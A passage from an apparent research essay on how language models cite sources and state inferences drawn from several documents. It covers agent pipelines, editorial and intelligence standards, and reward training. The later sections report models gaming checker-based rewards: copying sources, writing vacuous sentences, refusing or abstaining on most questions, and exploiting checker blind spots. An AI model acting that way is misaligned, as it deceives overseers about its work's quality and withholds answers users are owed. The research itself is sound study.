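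A reader who intends to check one claim may not care how the model found its sources, since a correct citation is enough to check it. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the sources it cites, matters more to a reader who can't easily check, as with a long medical or legal document, and who takes the citation as a sign of that reliance. Faithfulness also affects how well one correct answer predicts the next, because a model that answers from memory will keep giving an old answer after the documents change.

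Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case of citing afterwards. ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Compared with answers ChatGPT wrote after reading passages, these contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3% versus 40.4%), but their citation recall was much lower (26.7% versus 73.6%). Citing afterwards did much less harm in Guan's test with CAMS, which changed nothing else. Precision fell from 84% to 79%, although 11% of sentences ended up without a citation.

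Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation doesn't fit cross-source claims, because it requires each cited document to support the statement by itself. Neither Note A nor Note B supports Claim 1 by itself, so neither citation could be faithful under this definition. A natural extension would require that the documents together support the claim and that each one affect what the model writes.

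Changing one note at a time would test this. If Note A named Ola Brandt as finance director instead, a model that relied on it should write that Brandt signed. If Note A dated the appointment to 1 June, after the signing, the model should withdraw the claim. A model that still named Quorle as the signer would have used her name and job title but ignored when she was appointed. For Claim 2, the test could add different birth dates to Notes A and C. A model that had checked whether the two Quorles were the same woman would drop the connection, while one that had only matched their names might keep it.

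### Where research agents lose the evidence

Research agents make this harder, because the model that writes the final report may never see the original pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces mistakes through three open systems that divide work among agents. A *searcher* extracts or summarises web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* puts together the final report. Of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q also has a *planner* that prepares an outline, and MS-Agent has a *reporter* that drafts chapters.

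The researchers compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received, not with the original web pages. They distinguished four kinds of mistake:

- *Hallucination*: the agent's inputs do not support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the inputs support the sentence, but only with information that arrived without a citation.
- *Uncited output*: the agent had cited evidence but gave no citation.
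- *Insufficient citations*: the agent cited some of the evidence it needed but not all of it.

The last category includes cross-source claims that are sound but look fabricated. In one example, a researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, or about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The agent cited a press release that gave only the $1 billion figure. The percentage came from two other documents that the agent had read but not cited, so a reader who checked the press release would find no support for it.

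To trace a mistake in the final report, the researchers started with the agent that wrote the sentence and worked backwards until they found an agent that had made an error. The table omits the searchers, which caused almost none of the errors in the final reports.

| System | Agent | Its sentences with mistakes | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
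| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet most errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a sentence that the researcher already got wrong, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. Each agent's share of the errors therefore shows the last point where a developer could catch them, and earlier agents may have caused more errors than the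 table indicates.

Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final-report errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, a sentence that failed the citation check usually had support somewhere in the agent's inputs. TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every stage, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength matters more than how the agents are arranged, but they did not test the two separately.

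Agents that summarized one page at a time were the most reliable. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, TrajectoryKit's single-page summaries in 14.9%, and AI-Q's summaries of several pages in 62.0%. Different models wrote these summaries, so the gap may not come entirely from combining pages.

The study then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the snippets and to 91% with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gain in recall is uncertain.

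GPT-5 mini assigned the labels. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. It could also fail to detect that two people with the same name had been treated as one. If a researcher's note combined Notes A and C into a profile of a single Ana Quorle, the orchestrator could repeat the profile with all its citations intact. The method would trace the error to the researcher only if GPT-5 mini detected that nothing in the original notes identified the two women as the same person.

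### What a citation for an inference would contain

A citation for a cross-source claim should give the sources, the linking premises and the support for each premise. For the three claims about Port Ebble Ferries, it might look like this:

| Claim | Sources | Linking premise | Support for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quorle signed the charter | A, B | She was still finance director on 20 May | Less than twelve weeks had passed, and finance directors seldom leave so soon |
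| | | She held the post alone | Note B refers to "the finance director" |
| 2. Someone with a fine for insider trading signed it | A, B, C | Both premises of Claim 1 | As above |
| | | The Quorle in court is the finance director | The shared name only |
| 3. Norrick won the charter because of her past | A, B, C | All the premises of Claim 2 | As above |
| | | The charter would probably have gone elsewhere without her past | None |

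Readers can now see the weakness of Claim 2 without opening the notes. The table also shows where support comes from general knowledge, which they may want to question even though there is no document to cite.

None of these studies tested citations in this form, but existing methods could supply parts of it. Exact quotations, as in CAMS, would identify the words behind each fact. Labeling sentences as "inference" would show which ones need a stated premise, while quotations and paraphrases could keep ordinary citations. ALCE's scoring could treat each premise as a sentence with its own citations. Note D would then no longer count as irrelevant, because it would support the premise that the two Quorles are the same woman. Without it, the only evidence for this would be their shared name.

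A model could also invent a plausible premise after writing the claim, which would be another form of post-rationalisation. Changing the notes would help detect this. If a model states that Claim 1 depends on Quorle still being in the post, adding a note that she resigned on 10 May should make it withdraw the claim.

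## What should a model say when an inference is plausible but unproven?

A table of premises suits a reader who wants to audit a claim, but most people who ask a question want an answer in a sentence or two, so the wording has to show how far to trust the inference. When a conclusion is plausible but unproven, encyclopedia editors leave it out, intelligence analysts state it with a likelihood, and some medical researchers have published it as a hypothesis for others to test.

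### Leaving the conclusion out

Wikipedia's no-original-research policy forbids editors from combining sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. If one source states A and another states B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published that argument about the same topic.

The ban on implying a conclusion applies even when the implication comes from a word or two. One of the policy's examples is that the United Nations aims to keep the peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars". Both facts may have good sources, yet the sentence suggests that the organisation has failed. Changing "but" to "and" and "160 wars" to "only 160 wars" suggests the opposite. The Munich court was more lenient and would prohibit an implied claim only if the text forced it on readers.

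In another example, a writer called Smith accused a writer called Jones of plagiarism for copying references out of someone else's book. An editor who added a Harvard manual's definition of plagiarism would suggest that Jones was innocent. The definition may be accurate, but the manual doesn't discuss Jones. Note C has the same defect when used as a source on the charter, because it doesn't mention the ferry company.

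The policy does allow routine calculations, such as working out someone's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources. An editor could work out that the charter came 80 days after Quorle's appointment. But editors should not compare statistics from sources that used different methods, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it ranked LIMO above s1.

The rule lets a reader check an article by finding each statement in a source, without trusting the reasoning of an editor who may be anonymous. It also limits how far editors can push their own opinions. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales has remarked that people who would never build a new theory of physics out of published experiments may fail to see that the same restraint applies to history.

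The rule excludes false inferences, but it also excludes sound ones, such as Claim 1. Encyclopedia editors can accept this because they can wait until a historian or journalist publishes the conclusion. But someone who gives a research agent 40 documents is often asking because nobody has published the answer.

### Stating a likelihood

American intelligence analysts work under nearly the opposite instruction. They are told to present every judgement useful to their readers and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. The instruction comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

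The directive, ICD 203, grew out of intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that expressed confidence without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in 2004, that someone check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

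An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of these terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

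ODNI separates likelihood from *confidence*, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst might think it likely that two records describe the same woman, with high confidence if that estimate comes from a population register or low confidence if it is a guess. ODNI does not allow analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

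Analysts must also distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption that bridges an important gap in the information is a linking premise. Analysts should state it, explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, name evidence that would change their minds. Because analysts state both these premises and likelihoods, this practice comes closest of the three to the definition of a valid cross-source inference.

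A language model's main difficulty is producing the probability. Kamath and colleagues found that models seldom gave middling scores even where people did, but the directive's scale has three terms between 20% and 80%. A badly estimated "likely" may be worse than no estimate, because the fixed vocabulary makes a guess look like a measurement. Sentences about assumptions also lengthen an answer, and a report with 100 inferences cannot explain every one at this length.

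### Publishing a hypothesis

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a link between two sets of medical articles. One reported that fish oil changes the blood in several ways, such as making it less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, can have abnormally viscous blood. No article had connected the two findings, so Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

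This was the first well-known case of literature-based discovery. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the method they developed from it. They look for one literature that links A to B and another that links B to C, then check that the two don't cite each other and that other articles don't cite them together. If so, the link from A to C is probably new. They say their aim is to point out a link that may be worth investigating, not to "prove" it.

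Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) welcomed their first report as support for his approach. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported the full results. The trial randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time in the cold before an attack began had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had attacks in the cold test at one of the later visits, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

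The benefit did not extend to patients whose attacks came from another disease. In his letter, Swanson had quoted a conclusion about "patients with Raynaud's", so the details narrowed the claim that could be supported. Later evidence was weaker still. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled randomised trials of alternative treatments for the condition, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant differences for any nutritional supplement. It rated most of the trials it covered as poor quality. More than 20 years after Swanson's article, the evidence still supported little more than "might help".

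Another of the pair's ideas, that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, has more support. Swanson proposed it from 11 indirect connections, and more than 12 research groups later reported either low magnesium in patients or improvement after supplements. A case involving Alzheimer's disease shows why a model should still present such an inference as a hypothesis. Some clinical evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin protected against the disease, while an indirect chain that Swanson and Smalheiser found suggested that it could make patients' thinking worse. A model that read only the articles in that chain could present the harmful effect as established.

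Publishing hypotheses is useful only if somebody has time to test them, and there can be a great many. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed unstated links to Raynaud's and ranked them by how many intermediate terms they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th on a similar list for migraine. The ranks show how many candidates an automatic method can put ahead of a good one, though they are little evidence about Swanson's judgement, because he hadn't searched in this way.

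### Six answers about the charter

To apply the intelligence standard, a model needs probabilities. Under the earlier illustrative figures, Claim 1 is at least 80% likely, which just reaches "very likely". For Claim 2, if ten people are called Ana Quorle, a match on the name alone is 10% likely to be right, or "very unlikely". A model following each practice might write:

| Practice | Claim 1: Quorle signed the charter | Claim 2: someone with a fine for insider trading signed it |
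|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | "The finance director of Port Ebble Ferries signed the charter on 20 May 2024." | Nothing. The report leaves out the fine. |
| ICD 203 | "Ana Quorle very likely signed the charter. This assumes that she was still the company's only finance director, a post she took up on 1 March." | "A court fined an Ana Quorle for insider trading in 2019. She is very unlikely to be the finance director who signed, because ten people have that name and nothing else connects the two." |
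| Literature-based discovery | "Quorle may have signed the charter. The signature page would settle it." | "The finance director who signed may be the Ana Quorle whom a court fined in 2019. Comparing their birth dates would test this." |

Under a strict reading of Wikipedia's rule, a writer also couldn't put Quorle's appointment next to the sentence about the charter, because that would imply Claim 1. That seems excessive for such an ordinary inference. The intelligence version is the most informative answer to "who signed?", and phrasing it as a hypothesis makes a well-supported claim sound like a hunch.

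The hypothesis is the worst of the three for Claim 2. Swanson's method suited fish oil because a false hypothesis about it would mainly have wasted researchers' time, but a false hypothesis about a named woman can harm her as soon as people read it, whether or not anyone compares the birth dates.

What a model should say therefore depends partly on how much harm a false link would do. If someone else signed the charter, Claim 1 credits the wrong executive with a routine act. A mistake in Claim 2 would do far more harm, so a model should be much more confident before asserting it.

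The model should also consider how easily the reader can check the inference. A compliance officer at a bank may have the finance director's birth date on file and could confirm or rule out a possible match in a minute. Someone who glances at a search summary has nothing to check the match against and will probably not look further.

The user's question can also change what an honest answer has to include. If the user asks who signed the charter, the fine is irrelevant. ODNI similarly says analysts should include information that identifies a person only when it serves a specific analytic purpose. But if the user asks whether anyone who signed has a court record, omitting the fine would misleadingly suggest that the search found nothing. The model should say that a court fined someone with the same name as the finance director, and that the notes do not show whether they are the same person.

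### Hedges that insinuate

Claim 2 can still do harm with "may" added. "The finance director may have a fine for insider trading" raises the suspicion, and the writer can reply that it was only a possibility. A writer can join almost any two facts this way. A model that learned to hedge every doubtful connection could produce as many damaging associations as before while making fewer statements a checker would mark as false. An "inferred" label like the one in typed provenance has the same weakness.

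A better label names the missing premise. For Claim 2, the answer would say that only a name connects the two women and that a birth date could settle the question. This follows the intelligence rule about assumptions that bridge gaps. The reader learns how weak the evidence is and what to look for, and Quorle has a specific statement to rebut.

The requirement would also stop some claims before anyone reads them. To hedge Claim 3 properly, a model would have to write something like "Norrick may have won the charter because of her past, if it would otherwise have gone to another company, but the notes contain no evidence of that." Having to spell this out gives a writer a good reason to delete the sentence, whereas adding only "may" does not.

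Still, naming the premise does not remove the harm entirely. A reader who forgets most of the answer might remember "Quorle" and "insider trading". The intelligence version of Claim 2 has this problem even though it describes the match as very unlikely. So a model should check whether the user needs the connection before choosing a hedge. If the user asked only about the charter, leaving out the fine is better than hedging it carefully.

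### Do readers notice the warnings?

Careful wording helps only if it changes what readers believe. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of warning on 12 people in Japan. The participants read a model's answers about fictional companies and had five minutes to complete a three-question quiz on each. They could open the source documents at any time. The researchers had planted errors in many of the answers, using statements that the documents either contradicted or did not support.

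Each participant worked through 20 answers with each of four displays:

| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours plus a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly improved accuracy over none. Highlighting that distinguished the two kinds of problem scored highest, but its advantage over a single colour was small enough to be chance. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy, although participants tended to rank that display as the most useful. They also opened the source documents less often with explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for the colours alone. The evidence for that difference is weak, but it suggests that some readers relied on the explanation instead of checking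 the sources.

Wrong labels may do harm. In a further test, the researchers reversed the labels on half of the answers. Participants answered 78.6% of questions correctly when the labels were reversed and 90.0% when they were not. The two groups contained different questions, and everyone took this test last, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

These results give some reason to mark doubtful sentences by type. They are weaker evidence about hedges, because the study coloured sentences and did not vary words such as "probably". The researchers had also told participants to treat highlights as cues for checking, whereas someone reading a report might not notice the word "may". A colour for "unsupported" would not distinguish Claim 1 from Claim 2 if the detector flagged everything that no document states. A more direct test would be to show people four versions of Claim 2: a plain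 statement, one with "may", one labelled "inferred" and one that names the missing premise, then ask them a day later whether the finance director had been fined. The same test with Claim 1 would show whether the labels made readers doubt sound inferences.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" and giving wrong medication doses as examples of *execution errors*, in which a model understands a task but makes a mistake carrying it out. The suggested remedies include avoiding factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

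That last remedy supports naming the missing premise, because a user cannot weigh Claim 2 without knowing that it is based on a name. Expressing uncertainty would help with Claim 1, but it could produce the insinuating "may" in Claim 2.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists two principles that bear on inference, "State assumptions" and "Express uncertainty". Both were *guidelines*, the level of instruction that is easiest to override. OpenAI explains that context alone can override a guideline, even without an explicit request. A user who has been asking for one-line answers might therefore receive Claim 1 without its assumptions. That is often what the user wants, but leaving out the assumptions would be risky in an accusation against a real person.

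Guidance on unsupported premises is also relevant, because a false connection can begin with the user. Someone might ask why Port Ebble Ferries hired a finance director who had been fined for insider trading. A model that only offered reasons would accept Claim 2's identity premise without examining it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully match it.

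### The case for one strict rule

A developer could avoid all these judgements by applying Wikipedia's rule everywhere. Users would know what to expect, and an auditor could check each sentence by asking which source states it. A rule that varies with the harm of an error depends on the model to detect that harm. A model that has already merged the two Quorles will not identify Claim 2 as needing special care, because it treats the notes as describing one woman. It also cannot verify a user's claim to be a compliance officer.

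Hedges are also easily lost when research agents pass notes to one another. Hirsch and colleagues found that agents often drop citations along the way, and they could drop the word "may" just as easily. The next agent would then see an accusation stated as a finding. A model can avoid this by leaving the accusation out.

These are serious arguments, but a strict rule also requires judgement. To avoid implying a conclusion, a model must identify which facts readers will connect when they see them together, and a model that has mistaken two people for one will fail to do this too. The rule would also block valid inferences, and users who received the three notes separately might still infer Claim 2, without any warning about the name.

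A narrower strict rule keeps much of the benefit. A model could refuse to connect a damaging fact to a named person or company unless it has evidence beyond a matching name that the fact is about them. Without that evidence, it could mention a possible match only if the user's question calls for it and the answer names the missing premise. It could state other inferences along with how likely they are and any assumption that a reader might reasonably doubt. To apply this rule to Claim 2, the model would have to check whether the notes describe one Ana Quorle or two before it starts writing, because careful wording cannot correct a merge that the model has not noticed.

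## Why can a reward for supported claims discourage inference?

A policy on which inferences to state has little effect if the model learned in training that stating none is safer. Developers use checkers to train models as well as to audit them. In a typical setup, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker compares their claims with the sources, and the share of claims that pass is the reward for reinforcement learning. This is meant to reduce false claims, but a model can also raise its score by copying, because a checker rarely rejects a sentence that repeats the source word for word.

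### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose that a claim earns +1 if it passes the checker and −1 if it fails. A claim that passes with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If copied sentences pass 98% of the time, they earn an average of 0.96 each. If valid inferences pass only 70% of the time, because they are worded differently from the sources or depend on several passages, they earn an average of 0.40 each.

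When the reward is the average score over all claims, adding a valid inference lowers it. If five copied sentences average 0.96, adding one inference that scores 0.40 brings the average down to 0.87. Summing the scores would avoid this problem because the inference would add 0.40 to the total, but it would also encourage the model to pad its answers with copied sentences, which would add 0.96 each.

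An obvious remedy is an extra +1 for every inference that passes, which changes the average for inferences to 3p − 1. The pass rates here are illustrative:

| Claim | Pass rate | Basic reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Valid inference | 70% | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| False connection that the checker usually catches | 30% | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| False connection that the checker usually misses | 80% | 0.60 | 1.40 |

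The valid inference now beats copying, but so does any false connection that passes more than about 65% of the time.

Changing the size of the bonus doesn't solve this. With a bonus of b, an inference that passes with probability p earns (2 + b)p − 1 on average. For a valid inference with a 70% pass rate to beat copying, b must be above 0.8. At 0.8, a false connection also beats copying if it passes more than 70% of the time, and larger bonuses lower that threshold. So a bonus can rank valid inferences above copying, and copying above false connections, only if the checker passes valid inferences more often than false connections.

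A low average error rate for the checker may also be misleading, because a model in training can learn to write whichever false connections the checker misses. If the checker catches most of them but accepts a shared name as proof of identity, training would lead the model to write more sentences like Claim 2, that someone a court had fined for insider trading signed the charter.

### How much checkers favour copied sentences

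*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured these pass rates. It counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words came from verbatim runs of five or more words in the sources, and as authored otherwise. When Qwen3.5-9B answered open-ended questions from the ELI5 set, the checker passed 97% of its copied sentences and 76% of its authored ones. On the +1 and −1 scale, the average reward would be 0.94 for copied sentences and 0.52 for authored ones. On a set that supplied only one passage per question, the gap was much smaller, at 99% against 96%.

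The checker also passed authored sentences more often when they were closer to the source. In answers from two models, it passed 91% of the third of these sentences that were closest to a source sentence, and 75% of the third that were furthest from one.

Part of this penalty on authored sentences is justified. In another set of answers, where people had marked the errors, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. The study does not show how often the checker rejected *valid* inferences, so the 70% above remains an assumption. Inferences from several sources may score lower than other authored sentences, because this checker, like FactCG, scores long passages one piece at a time.

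### An early test on summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An entailment model read the article and the finished summary, and its confidence that the article entailed the summary became the main part of the reward. The rest was a penalty for drifting away from the original summariser, often called a *KL penalty*:

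reward = (1 − α) × entailment score − α × drift

Without that penalty, a model might lose its ability to summarise and instead write anything the article entails. The table compares the largest model before training with two trained versions. The version with the weaker penalty used an α of 0.1 and the other used 0.2. They also differed in how randomly they chose words.

| Measure | Before training | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
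|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the entailment model accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Summaries people judged fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Summary words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The summaries became shorter and borrowed more words from the source, though they did not copy long passages. People also preferred the shorter summaries. They judged 61% of the weaker-penalty version's summaries concise, compared with 35% before training. But the smallest model learned to write summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

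Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which police had arrested two people. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Claiming less is reasonable when the detail is wrong, but the same reward would also encourage a model to drop a sound inference that the checker tends to reject.

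The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% reflects errors the entailment model missed. By majority vote, people rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the weaker-penalty version, and 28 of those had a local error, usually an added name, number, place or job title. The entailment model had accepted most of them, so training did little to discourage such additions.

### Telling better grounding from more copying

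When a model's claims pass a check for support more often, the model may have become more accurate or may only be copying more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a way to tell which has happened. They divided a large set of news sentences with headlines into four groups by the share of headline words that came from the article, then trained a separate headline-writing model on each group, without any special method for improving accuracy.

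The system that borrowed the fewest words (50%) had 72% of its headlines judged faithful, and the one that borrowed the most (87%) had 89%. The four systems form a curve showing how much faithfulness copying alone can achieve. A new method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call *effective faithfulness* only if it lies above that curve. The last column of this table gives the curve's height, estimated by drawing straight lines between the four systems.

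| System | Words from the article | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary headline writer | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Training that drops hard-to-predict examples | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words a checker judged factual | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The two methods in the middle rows produced more faithful headlines than the ordinary writer, but no more faithful than extra copying would have. The selector did better while borrowing fewer words. It collected a headline from each of the four systems, scored them with a checker tuned on human judgements, and chose the least copied headline that passed. The differences are small for a test of 200 articles, but when the selector used human verdicts instead of the checker's, its headlines were 98% faithful with 64% of their words from the article. So better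 checking can considerably reduce the trade-off between faithfulness and copying.

By this standard, most of the gain that Roit and colleagues achieved looks real. In their weaker-penalty version, the borrowed share of words rose by six points, which would correspond to about three points of faithfulness on the middle of the headline curve, but human ratings of support rose by 29 points. The comparison is rough because the articles and raters differed.

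### What happened to longer answers

Longer answers give a model more ways to raise its score. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with the share of supported sentences as its reward, then tried two common defences. Their results come from ASQA, a set of questions that need several facts.

| Training | Sentences the checker passed | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts included |
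|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with KL and copying penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the plain reward, 81% of answers no longer contained any sentence the model had written itself. The KL penalty prevented the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. Adding a penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. Llama 3.1 8B exploited the plain reward differently, often writing sentences such as "A film was made." Its answers passed the checker 99.8% of the time but contained only 0.5% of the expected facts.

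As a remedy, Pham and colleagues propose crediting a sentence only if it is not copied, says more than the question does, and is supported by the passages. They also score each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate of authored sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%, without extra copying or refusals.

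Like a large bonus for inference, this remedy depends on the checker catching false connections. A copied sentence and an unsupported one both earn nothing, so a false connection with any chance of passing the checker has a higher expected reward than copying. The lower error rates suggest that the checker was good enough for these questions. But a close paraphrase of one passage earns as much as an inference from three passages, and the study did not score inferences from multiple passages separately.

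### Rewards for detail, relevance and coverage

Other researchers have added terms to the reward to discourage evasive answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) started with a reward based on the share of an answer's facts that web searches supported. They added a term for detail, which grew with the number of supported facts, and another for relevance, which a language model judged by comparing the answer with one from a reference model. The table gives averages over six test sets, with a small weight on the detail term.

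| Reward | Facts supported | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Here, a reward for accuracy alone did not reduce the number of supported facts, but it made answers less relevant, and rewarding detail made this worse. In an early experiment, a model identified Leon Wildes as an immigration lawyer, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then recited correct facts about immigration law. Including relevance in the reward largely prevented this kind of evasion.

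Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found clearer signs of shrinking answers. Their strictest reward required every sentence in an answer to be supported. On the illustrative figures above, ten copied sentences would earn such a reward 82% of the time, and adding one valid inference would lower that to 57%. In their tests, the reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B, from 21% to 41%. But the answers contained fewer factual sentences (11.7 instead of 16.0) and covered less of what the question called for (33% instead of 46%).

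The researchers measured coverage against a checklist that other models had written for each question. When they rewarded coverage alone, it rose to 55%, but only 10% of answers had full support. Their compromise put half the weight on support, 40% on coverage and 10% on relevance. This raised support to 27% and coverage to 50%, so they gave up most of the gain in support to keep the answers complete.

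Of these added terms, coverage could encourage inference the most. If the checklist for a question about the charter included "names the person who signed", the model would get a lower reward for leaving out Claim 1, that Quorle signed it. But Wang and colleagues told their judge to mark a factual sentence as unsupported if no clear excerpt supported it. A judge that looked for a single excerpt would reject Claim 1, as the DeepTRACE audit would.

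### Penalising only contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward that did not penalise claims just because the retrieved documents didn't state them. An answer earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted the documents and 0 otherwise. After this training, the average number of claims in biographies by Qwen3-8B fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model shortened these biographies mainly by leaving out errors. When the KL penalty was too weak, though, it produced brief answers with little information.

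This reward would not discourage Claim 1, since no note contradicts it. But no note contradicts Claim 2 or Claim 3 (that Norrick won the charter because of Quorle's past) either, so a model could earn the full reward for all three. The method is better at catching errors that a document can refute, such as a wrong birth year, than at judging connections that the documents don't address.

Answering "I don't know" also earns the full reward, and the trained model did so for 55% of the questions in PopQA. It was right on 40% of the questions it did answer, instead of 22%. When the researchers told it to guess, it scored as well as it had before training, so training had not removed the facts.

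A model can also learn to abstain every time. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training. If all the sampled answers to a hard question are either wrong or abstentions, and abstaining earns more than a wrong answer, then abstaining scores better than average. The model may then learn to abstain before it has found any right answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters never abstained on medical questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when it was 0.3.

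This outcome is avoidable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports training that improved abstention on unanswerable questions, explanations of what was missing, and accuracy on answerable questions, while making answers shorter. For cross-source claims, such explanations could name the missing premise, which a bare refusal does not.

### When more copying is the goal

Some researchers want models to copy more from their sources. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that faithfulness matters most in fields such as medicine. A doctor reading about a rare disease may not know enough to spot a faulty paraphrase, and a patient may have no doctor to ask. A quoted sentence also serves as its own evidence. *BLooP* (2026) also encourages copying by steering a summariser towards word pairs from the source, and human raters found no loss of readability.

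Long and colleagues trained models to prefer answers with long copied passages, using only 365 examples. On a test where the supplied text contradicted common knowledge, their version of Llama 3 8B followed the text 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. Copying may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers also added the correct conclusion to preferred training answers where they had it, and wrong conclusions to some rejected ones.

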